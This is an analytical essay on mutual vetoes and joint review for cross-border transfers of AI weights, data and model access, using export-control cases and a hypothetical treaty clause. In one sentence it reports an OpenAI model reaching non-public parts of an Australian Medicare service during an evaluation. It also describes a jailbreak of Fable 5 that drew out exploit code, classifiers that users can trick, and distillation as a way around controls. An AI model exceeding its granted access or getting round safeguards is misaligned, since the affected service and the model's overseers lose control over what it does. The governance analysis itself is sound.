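# Mutual vetoes and joint review for transfers of AI capabilities and data

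## What a mutual veto over a transfer is

A mutual veto is an agreed rule under which each party can block a certain kind of decision on its own. The term comes from political science. In the 1970s Arend Lijphart studied how countries with deep religious or linguistic divisions stay democratic, and counted the mutual veto among the four features of power-sharing. Knappskog (2001), in *Consociationalism*, describes its purpose as protecting each group from majority rule. Belgium has a mild version, in which three quarters of one language group in parliament can suspend a bill for a month and send it back to the government.

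Two states, or a company and a state, can apply the same rule to technology by agreeing that certain AI capabilities or data will pass between them, or on to others, only if neither vetoes the transfer. As of early December 2026, no agreement in force gives states such a power over AI transfers. There are precedents outside AI, one detailed draft treaty, and an old argument about whether vetoes protect people or merely obstruct decisions.

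### How a capability changes hands

A transfer is any act that gives another party an AI capability or data that it did not have. The simplest example is handing over a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. A developer can also hand over training methods, the code and techniques that get more out of the same hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer that receives methods two years ahead of its own gains about as much as it would from having nine times as many chips.

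A buyer can train and run its own models on chips it purchases or rents remotely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips. US export officials used to advise that their rules did not cover this service, but in November 2026 they issued a rule restricting it.

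Remote access to a model works in a similar way. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer sends requests and gets answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of leading US models remain in the country while their capabilities are on sale worldwide. Answers can also transfer a capability through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies part of the stronger model's skill without access to its weights.

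People also carry knowledge across borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

A sender can undo only some of these transfers. A developer can switch off remote access within a day, although the customer keeps whatever it has already learned or distilled. A developer can't switch off a file it has sent. Once weights are public, they "cannot be recalled", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because anyone can download, modify and share them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the safeguards built into such models are relatively easy to remove.

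Both documents are about public release. Giving a private copy of model weights or a dataset to a single recipient is a smaller step, and the recipient may promise to delete it on request. But the sender cannot be sure whether another copy exists. A veto over a transfer of weights or data is therefore useful only if a party can use it before the transfer.

### A laboratory in State A and a health agency in State B

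In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in State A has trained a biology model that predicts how changes in a protein affect disease. A health agency in State B wants to use it on hospital records. B's law forbids sending patient records to foreign servers, so the agency cannot use the model remotely and asks for the weights. In return, it offers a clinical dataset of treatment histories and genetic sequences, with the names removed, which the laboratory wants for training its next model.

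Each side can already refuse to hand over what it owns, but it has no say over what the other side does after a transfer. States A and B are open about their policies, but those policies conflict. State B's law lets its army's medical research institute use anything the health agency holds, but State A opposes all military use of biology models. State A's courts let police search genetic databases for relatives of suspects, but State B has promised its patients that no police force will ever see their records.

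### Divergent values, distrust and rivalry

A and B agree on what the model can do and who would use it, but they have "divergent values", meaning that they disagree on whether the use is acceptable. The same disagreement arises when one state would use face recognition on demonstrators, when a forensic tool could contribute to a defendant's execution, or when a filter removes posts that one government calls incitement and another calls dissent.

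Distrust is different from objection. It is doubt about whether the other party is telling the truth or will keep its word, and inspection can reduce it. If B could prove exactly what its army institute would do with the model, A would no longer have reason to distrust B, but it would still object to the transfer.

A rival, by contrast, objects to the other side having the model at all, however it is used. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the reasons states hold back from joint work on AI safety, because a leading state may fear that cooperation will improve a rival's capabilities relative to its own. Rivalry can persist even where values coincide. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That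 same week the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Real objections mix all three, and a state that wants to protect its industry has every reason to talk about ethics instead.

One way to handle divergent values is to keep them out of the agreement. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, notes that even the US and Western Europe, which have similar views on liberal government, differ over how far to put social welfare before corporate interests. Bayer proposes a treaty that covers only catastrophes every state wants to avoid and doesn't mention human rights. Governments would hold a veto over its basic standards. This may suit a common danger, but it does little for A and B, who disagree about ordinary uses of what they want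 to exchange.

### Five arrangements

Under unilateral licensing, one government decides. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the order came in an unpublished letter, so its exact scope and reasons are known mostly at second hand. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s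 Fable and Mythos models* (2026) reports that the government lifted most of the restrictions after about three weeks, once Anthropic had added new safeguards. Foreign governments whose citizens lost access had no formal say in the order.

Double licensing means that two governments each require their own permit for the same transfer, without any agreement between them. For example, the US requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and China has also demanded its own approval. Either government can block a sale, as in a mutual veto, but neither owes the other a reason or a deadline, and either can change its rules at any time.

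In a consultation, the parties talk and then each decides for itself what to do. The US–China "Super Intelligence" Dialogue of September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but neither gained the power to stop what the other sells or shares.

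A no-objection procedure lets a proposal pass if nobody objects by a deadline. Sanctions committees of the UN Security Council handle many requests this way, and any member can block a request by objecting. The procedure closely resembles a mutual veto, except that a party that misses the deadline can no longer block the proposal.

A mutual veto in the strict sense rests on an agreement that lets either party stop a transfer on its own. The best-known precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to pass atomic information to third parties without each other's consent.

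Applied to the weights that the laboratory in A wants to send, the five work out as follows.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the weights going to B | What happens if State B's government stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral licensing by A | State A | The transfer goes ahead once A grants a licence |
| Double licensing | State A or State B, each under its own law | No transfer, because B's permit is missing |
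| Consultation | Nobody, under the agreement itself | The transfer goes ahead |
| No-objection procedure | State A or State B, before the deadline | The transfer goes ahead when the deadline passes |
| Mutual veto | State A or State B | Whatever default the parties have agreed |

B's veto matters less for the model going to its own health agency than for the clinical data moving the other way and for anything that either side later wants to pass to a third country. B may seem to have little reason to block the model.

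### How close AI governance has come

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the closest published design to a mutual veto over transfers. Its governing council starts with two members, the United States and China. A technical body under the council must approve every transfer of AI chips, with at least 14 days' notice, and each council member can veto the body's decisions. Either country could therefore stop a shipment between any two parties to the treaty. The draft applies the same idea to training. A run above 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs written approval from both a US and a Chinese inspector on site, and runs above 10²⁴ are banned. Other signatories get no veto. According to the draft, the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

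Existing arrangements are much looser. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, gives as reference cases for international coordination the Hiroshima Process, the memorandum between the US and UK AI safety institutes, the summits that followed the 2023 meeting at Bletchley, and the international network of safety institutes. These arrangements cover shared principles, research and testing. Each country keeps controls such as licensing under its own law, and an agreement can at most harmonise them. The newest understanding, on humans in military decisions, is even less developed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how it would work.

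### Why parties might want one

*Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* (Haymond, 2020) reviews the general argument for vetoes in governments that rival groups share after a conflict. Lijphart starts from the problem that a minority with its fair share of seats can still lose every vote on the matters it cares about most, and a veto protects it there. A and B hold no votes, but the same reasoning applies to them because each is exposed to harms that the other would find tolerable. Joanne McEvoy, a scholar of power-sharing, adds that a guaranteed veto can persuade wary groups to enter the arrangement, which is probably the more important point for AI. State B may never release its patients' data unless it can block the next recipient. In that case, A loses nothing by accepting the veto, because it would not have received the data otherwise.

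Rivals sometimes share technology without such a guarantee. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A biology model is much harder to share this way, because a hospital and an army institute can use the same weights.

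Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue for a veto over AI transfers and deployments on grounds such as credible military integration or surveillance of marginalised groups. They have universities, funders and affected communities in mind rather than states. They object that when many actors handle a technology in turn, each can blame the others. In their model, *n* actors each coordinate with probability α, and the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, that share is about 13%. The formula illustrates how enforceable responsibility shrinks as more actors are involved, but it is no evidence that a veto would restore it, because the model simply assumes a share of 100% with a veto. Sahoo and colleagues also admit that hostile actors could capture the veto.

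### Why parties might refuse

The obvious worry is that a mutual veto will cause paralysis. The political scientist Donald Horowitz, whom Haymond quotes, considers "immobilism" a strong possibility wherever groups hold robust guarantees of this kind, and very hard to escape once it sets in. Shane Kelleher warns that a group that never accepted the arrangement will use its veto to wreck it. States are more likely to abuse a veto by using it to win concessions on unrelated issues. For example, B might block a harmless update to the biology model until A gives way on fishing rights.

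Lijphart expected groups to use vetoes sparingly because secure groups have less need to block decisions, leaders want to avoid deadlock, and anyone who uses a veto freely invites the other side to do the same. Haymond studied Northern Ireland, Belgium, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Kosovo and Macedonia, and concluded that vetoes can protect vital interests if they cover a limited range of subjects and trigger compulsory mediation, but that no design helps much where the parties do not accept the arrangement at all.

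This record applies only partly to transfers. Deadlock harms A and B less than it harms a country, because a blocked transfer leaves them where they were, while a blocked legislature cannot govern. It still harms the patients who would have benefited. However, states can withdraw from an agreement far more easily than communities can leave a country.

The remaining objection is that a state with a veto partner gives up some sovereignty, because it no longer decides alone what its own laboratories may share. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject any US–China bargain in which one side restrains itself only because the other does, though they do not use the word "sovereignty". They want regular exchanges of technical information that exclude export controls and access to US models. Even the more ambitious positions they criticise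 stop well short of a veto. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours some agreed constraints on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo wants agreed red lines and a crisis mechanism. MacCarthy and Schonander's caution looks right for the two leading AI powers, given how little they trust each other.

A and B are in an easier position because each is waiting for something the other has, which gives each a reason to use its veto sparingly. That reason weakens once both copies have arrived.

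## Defining covered transfers and what triggers a stop

Before A and B exchange anything, they have to agree on which transfers the veto covers and the trigger, meaning the event or finding that halts a transfer or starts a review. If they leave these terms vague, a state that regrets the deal can call almost anything a covered transfer and almost any news a reason to stop it. Export control officials have faced the same drafting problem for decades, so their rules are the obvious place to start.

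### Writing the scope

The simplest method is to list the items. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, keeps such a list. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that a Biden-era rule would have added model weights to it, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Senders can easily check a list, but it omits whatever its drafters did not foresee. Names are also a poor way to identify software. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are one model sold under two names with different safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, since a request can reach a restricted model under another label. A and B could instead identify the weights by a digital fingerprint of the file, but any further training changes the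 fingerprint.

A numerical threshold covers models that nobody has named yet. Training compute is the usual choice because the developer knows the figure early, but a fixed limit goes out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the rate assumed in the draft superintelligence treaty, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take about 10²³ in two years, and a limit of 10²⁴ will no longer cover it. A specialised biology model can also be much smaller than a general chatbot, so a limit set for chatbots would probably not cover the biology model that A and B care about. Counting chips works for hardware shipments but not for file transfers. An evaluation score measures the capability itself, but it depends on the test and on how hard the testers try.

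The parties have to write down the numerical threshold they choose. In June 2026 an administration official told Axios that any model at "Mythos level" or above would have to go through the government (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). No developer can test a model against that description. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a holding category already on its list.

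Under a catch-all, the sender needs permission to transfer any item if the recipient is likely to use it for something dangerous. US rules include one for military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A catch-all can cover an ordinary tool that no list would mention, but it works only if somebody knows the intended use, and the recipient can lie about that. Governments can also apply a catch-all beyond its stated targets. Commerce cited the US provision in its June order on the two Claude models but applied the order to every foreigner worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

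Remote access needs its own rule because lawyers disagree over whether using a model through the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June order assumed the opposite. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was then considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it. A and B can avoid this dispute by writing that remote access counts as a covered transfer.

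The parties would still have to decide whose access matters. The US chip rule of November 2026 uses location and ownership. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. A rule that names countries gives buyers a reason to look for an unlisted one.

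Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covers a visiting researcher who learns a method and takes it home, but it makes employers sort their staff by nationality. A and B would do better to sort staff by employer, because A is worried about a scientist from B's army institute who holds a part-time post at the health agency, whatever the scientist's nationality. The scope should also include takeovers, since a deal such as Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus can move models and staff together without anyone exporting a file.

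### Why distillation is hard to cover

Suppose the health agency had only remote access to the biology model. It sends two million questions about protein changes and trains its own model on the answers. The new model is not on any list. Training on answers usually takes far less computation than training the original model did, so the new model falls below the compute threshold. A catch-all rule applies only if A learns the purpose, and each question looks like ordinary medical work. A remote-access rule covers the questions, but A has already approved them.

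Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to receiving it because distillation is possible. Harvard Law Review responds that the mere possibility of extraction should not turn access into an export, since the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs even though an engineer can laboriously work back from them to the source code. This is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules but less helpful for writing new ones, because Anthropic has repeatedly warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models by systematic questioning.

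It is better to regulate what distillation produces. If any model trained on the biology model's answers counts as a covered item, the agency may ask as many questions as it likes but may not pass the resulting model to the army. A recipient can still evade the rule by hiding the training, which is a serious weakness here because B will hold the weights on its own servers and A will not see the questions.

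### Four kinds of trigger

Under the strictest trigger, every covered transfer automatically waits for approval, without anyone having to object. The party that wants the transfer must apply and show that it is acceptable. This suits a delivery that nobody can undo, such as a set of weights. It works badly for routine transfers, because a monthly bug fix joins the same queue as the first delivery, and overworked reviewers are likely to start approving applications without reading them.

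Alternatively, transfers go ahead unless any party to the agreement objects. The agreement's terms determine whether that party must prove something, must give a reason, or only has to say no. This arrangement fails if a party never learns of the transfer, or if it stays silent when told and changes its mind later. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government stopped it three days later. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected.

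A stop can also depend on a defined event, such as a security incident, a test score above an agreed level or a broken promise. The party invoking the stop has to show that the event happened. This trigger is the narrowest and the easiest to defend in public, but it works only if someone discovers the event, and the party best placed to notice a leak has a good reason not to report it. Outsiders may report a leak instead, for their own reasons.

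Finally, software can trigger a stop without any human decision. Anthropic runs classifiers, small AI systems that monitor each conversation with a model and block those that look dangerous. Nobody has to prove anything at that moment, because people set the threshold in advance. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that users can still trick them. If the agency's staff send 20,000 harmless requests a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 20 false alarms a day. A and B could tolerate that if each alarm blocked one request, but not if each alarm froze the whole exchange.

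### The order of 12 June 2026

The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows what happens when a government stops a transfer without a written trigger. Ten days earlier, a White House executive order on advanced AI had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls at about the same time, after learning that an entity abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had not needed a threat to withdraw the access.

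Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with White House officials on June 11, on a call that Fortune (2026) reports was about something else. At least five other companies also called the administration.

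According to an Anthropic source, officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main demand, which was that Anthropic, until further notice, get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person "wherever located". Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

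Since Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, Americans lost access too, and Lutnick seems to have wanted this. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night when he realised the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is accurate, the administration used a rule about foreigners to cut off Americans' access as well.

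### The grounds and the critics

According to Reuters reporter Freifeld, the ground given in the letter was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Lutnick gave no facts to support this legal ground. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said such a letter didn't require one.

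Administration officials blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the company knew that a jailbreak could happen, released the model anyway and then dismissed Amazon's report, when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. In its defence, Anthropic cited its findings that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic is not neutral here, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

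The legal criticism was broader. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do so through a statutory process based on technical facts.

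### How the government lifted it

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the first fixes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither side has published the tests.

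On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could vet its users one by one.

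Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and report any it finds, to cooperate with officials on how it releases its existing and later models, and to reveal cases of malicious use. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change, which hardly limits Commerce because circumstances always change.

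### What a written trigger would have changed

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might well score high on the last two, because the technique, as Anthropic describes it, was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

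The outcome would therefore depend on how the parties combine the scores. If they add them, the finding gets a middling total and they still disagree. If they require a minimum gain over existing tools, the finding does not trigger a stop. The second rule is better for deciding when to stop a transfer, because blocking one model achieves little when a user can get the same help from another.

A written trigger would also have obliged the government to hand over its evidence. Other models could then have been tested against Amazon's report before the shutdown, or during a short one. Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to fix, instead of offering changes and waiting to hear whether they were enough.

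It would not have settled everything, because the government may have had secret evidence that it would not share. A severe jailbreak can do damage while people are still scoring it, so the parties need both a final veto and a hold that suspends a transfer while they answer questions. An agreement between A and B would also not prevent A's government from issuing such an order under its own law. If B's hospitals relied on remote access, they could lose the model overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did. That risk gives B another reason to ask for the weights.

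### The US–China incident channel

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints side by side the American and Chinese statements of September 2026 on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. In closely matching terms, the two governments promise another exchange by or in November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither statement obliges them to report any particular incident or to stop anything after receiving a report. The subject is "super intelligence" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one, a difference that could matter if the governments ever disagree about whether the channel covers a modest system.

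EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public documents do not specify who staffs the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

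The published wording does not settle whether the United States should tell China about an incident like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The model was American, but the incident affected a third country, and the known damage was small. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

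The November talks added little on this point, and none of the accounts cited here gives a threshold for reporting an incident. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The understanding on humans in military decisions came out of the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

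Even a well-defined channel of this kind would carry only alerts. A government that sends an alert gives up some information and perhaps some pride, and the other government decides how to respond. Because a stop takes away the other side's access, parties should require much better evidence for a stop than for an alert, which they should send even on weak evidence. An alert also should not automatically trigger a stop, because a party that loses access each time it reports a problem will soon quit reporting them.

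### The clause for A and B

A and B need prior approval for deliveries, because nobody can undo them, and event triggers for what happens afterwards. It is harder to decide which models trained on the clinical data to cover. If the clause covered all of them, B could block every sale of the laboratory's next model, and the laboratory would refuse to sign. B's promise to its patients concerns their records, so the clause covers only models from which a tester can recover a record.

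> **Clause 1. Scope and triggers** (1) This agreement covers the biology model's weights, the clinical dataset, every copy or altered version of either, any model that a party trains on the biology model's outputs, and any model trained on the dataset if a tester can recover a patient's record from that model. (2) It also covers any other software or data that a party supplies knowing that the recipient will combine it with these items for military or police work. (3) Transfers include remote access, access by anyone of any nationality who works for another organisation, and the sale of an organisation that holds a covered item. (4) Nobody may make a covered transfer until State A and State B have both approved it. Approval of a delivery includes use by the recipient's staff named in the annex. Software fixes that leave the weights unchanged require only notice. (5) After a delivery, either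 State may place a hold on further deliveries and remote access by showing in writing that one of these events has happened: a copy has left the agreed systems; an organisation outside the annex has used a covered item; someone has identified a patient; or the model has scored above the level in the annex on an agreed test. (6) An automatic alarm suspends only the account that set it off. The party that runs the system must alert the other State at once, but an alert does not by itself start a hold.

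## How many parties should be able to block

Under Clause 1, a transfer between A and B needs approval from both states. Others could ask for a veto too, such as the laboratory, the health agency, an organisation of B's patients or a panel of outside scientists. Each extra veto will stop some harmful transfers that everyone else would have let through. It will also stop some harmless ones, and these add up quickly as the number of vetoes grows.

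### What an extra veto costs

Suppose every reviewer misses 30% of harmful transfers and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones. These rates are made up, since nobody has measured them for AI transfers. Suppose also that the reviewers err independently, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If either of two reviewers can block, a harmful transfer goes through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. A harmless transfer goes through only when both clear it, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so the pair wrongly stops the other 19%. With *n* reviewers, the probability of missing a harmful transfer is 0.3ⁿ and the probability of stopping a harmless one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

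The value of a second veto depends on how common harmful transfers are and how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose that 1 transfer in 20 is harmful, so that 1,000 proposals contain 50 harmful transfers and 950 harmless ones. One reviewer lets 15 harmful transfers through and stops 95 harmless ones, while two reviewers let 4.5 through and stop 180.5. The second veto therefore prevents 10.5 harmful transfers but adds 85.5 wrongful stops. If a missed harmful transfer does damage H and a wrongful stop does damage W, the second veto is worthwhile when 10.5H is greater than 85.5W, or when H is more than about 8 times W. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

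| Reviewers who can each block alone | Missed harm | Wrongful stops | The last veto added pays if a missed harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 2.7 wrongful stops |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 8.1 wrongful stops |
| 3 | 2.7% | 27% | 24 wrongful stops |
| 4 | 0.8% | 34% | 73 wrongful stops |
| 5 | 0.2% | 41% | 220 wrongful stops |

The last column triples with every row because each reviewer leaves only 30% of the harmful transfers for the next to catch but 90% of the harmless ones for the next to stop by mistake, and 0.9 divided by 0.3 is 3. The figures also depend heavily on the share of transfers that are harmful. If 1 transfer in 200 is harmful, a second veto is worthwhile only when a missed harm is more than about 85 times as bad as a wrongful stop.

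Even the second veto is hard to justify for a bug fix, but a ratio of 220 could easily be too low for the weights of a biology model that might help someone design a pathogen.

A group can also have many reviewers without giving each of them a veto. Suppose five reviewers have the same error rates, and a transfer is blocked only if at least two object. They miss 3.1% of harmful transfers and wrongly stop 8.1% of harmless ones. Both rates are lower than for a single reviewer or for a pair with a veto each. This is k-of-n approval with four signatures required out of five, and engineers can build such thresholds into hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses unanimous approval and supermajorities for chips that enforce agreed rules.

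### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Assuming independence is optimistic, because A's officials and B's officials would both start from the laboratory's own test report. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, both groups would probably miss it.

Suppose that in 10% of harmful cases the evidence misleads every reviewer, and that in the rest the reviewers err independently, often enough that each still misses 30% of harmful transfers overall. Two reviewers then miss 14% of harmful transfers instead of 9%. Five miss 10% instead of 0.2%, and a hundred would also miss about 10%. If their wrongful stops are still independent, the five still stop 41% of harmless transfers. The fifth veto is now worth adding only if a missed harm is more than about 730 times as bad as a wrongful stop.

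Wrongful stops can overlap too, for instance when an alarming news story frightens both governments about the same harmless transfer. If both kinds of error overlap to the same degree, the break-even figure for the second veto stays at 8, but the second reviewer stops fewer additional transfers, both harmful and harmless.

Reviewers may also look less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking. If their errors are independent, two careless reviewers who each miss 55% of harmful transfers let through about as many as one careful reviewer who misses 30%. Reviewers with different skills can do better than that. If A's experts know weapons and B's know medical privacy, each is likely to catch what the other overlooks. Separate tests and separate expertise therefore help A and B more than a third or fourth signature on the same report.

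### The lone objector

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem. In one example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and each must decide whether to publish the discovery. All of them mean well, but their estimates of the benefit differ. Any one of them can publish, so the most optimistic estimate decides, and a larger group is more likely to publish something it should have kept secret. The paper also covers cases where any one agent can block an initiative. The most pessimistic estimate then decides, and a larger group is more likely to block a worthwhile one.

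Their remedy is for each agent to become less willing to act alone. The table gives some idea of how much less. With two reviewers, a particular reviewer is the only one to object to 10.5 harmful transfers and 85.5 harmless ones out of every 1,000 proposals, so the lone objector is right about 11% of the time. With five reviewers, the lone objector is right less than once in 200 times. Blocking may still be correct if the harm would be bad enough, and the break-even ratios are still 8 for two reviewers and 220 for five.

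When a transfer needs everyone's approval, one reviewer's vote changes the result only if all the others approve. A reviewer who realizes this may stop voting honestly and instead vote as though the others had all approved. Suppose a missed harm is as bad as 100 wrongful stops. A reviewer in a group of five who has found something worrying would conclude that the other four must have found nothing, and approve. But if all five reason this way, a reviewer can no longer infer from the other four approvals that those colleagues found nothing.

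Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed this problem for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, jurors who must convict unanimously sometimes vote guilty against their own evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant approaches zero under majority rule but not under unanimity. Approving a transfer corresponds to convicting, so five parties with vetoes could let through much more harm than the table suggests.

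The experimental evidence is more favorable to unanimity. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had groups of three and six people play out the jury problem in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Under unanimity, many participants voted against their own information, as the theory predicts, but the groups still produced fewer wrongful convictions than under majority rule. Peter Coughlan showed in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that the problem disappears in the model if jurors want nearly the same thing and first compare their evidence in a preliminary vote. A and B can compare evidence, but his result doesn't cover them because they want different things.

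### When a block is no mistake

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone would agree on which transfers are harmful if they had all the facts. Parties with different values would not. If A blocks a new version of the biology model because B's army doctors would use it, A believes it has prevented harm, while B believes the transfer was wrongly blocked.

Requiring two objections out of five would not work here. If the other four reviewers see nothing wrong with military medicine, they outvote A on the one subject for which it wanted a veto. A party that needs protection for its own values has to be able to block a transfer alone, even if the group would make few errors without that power.

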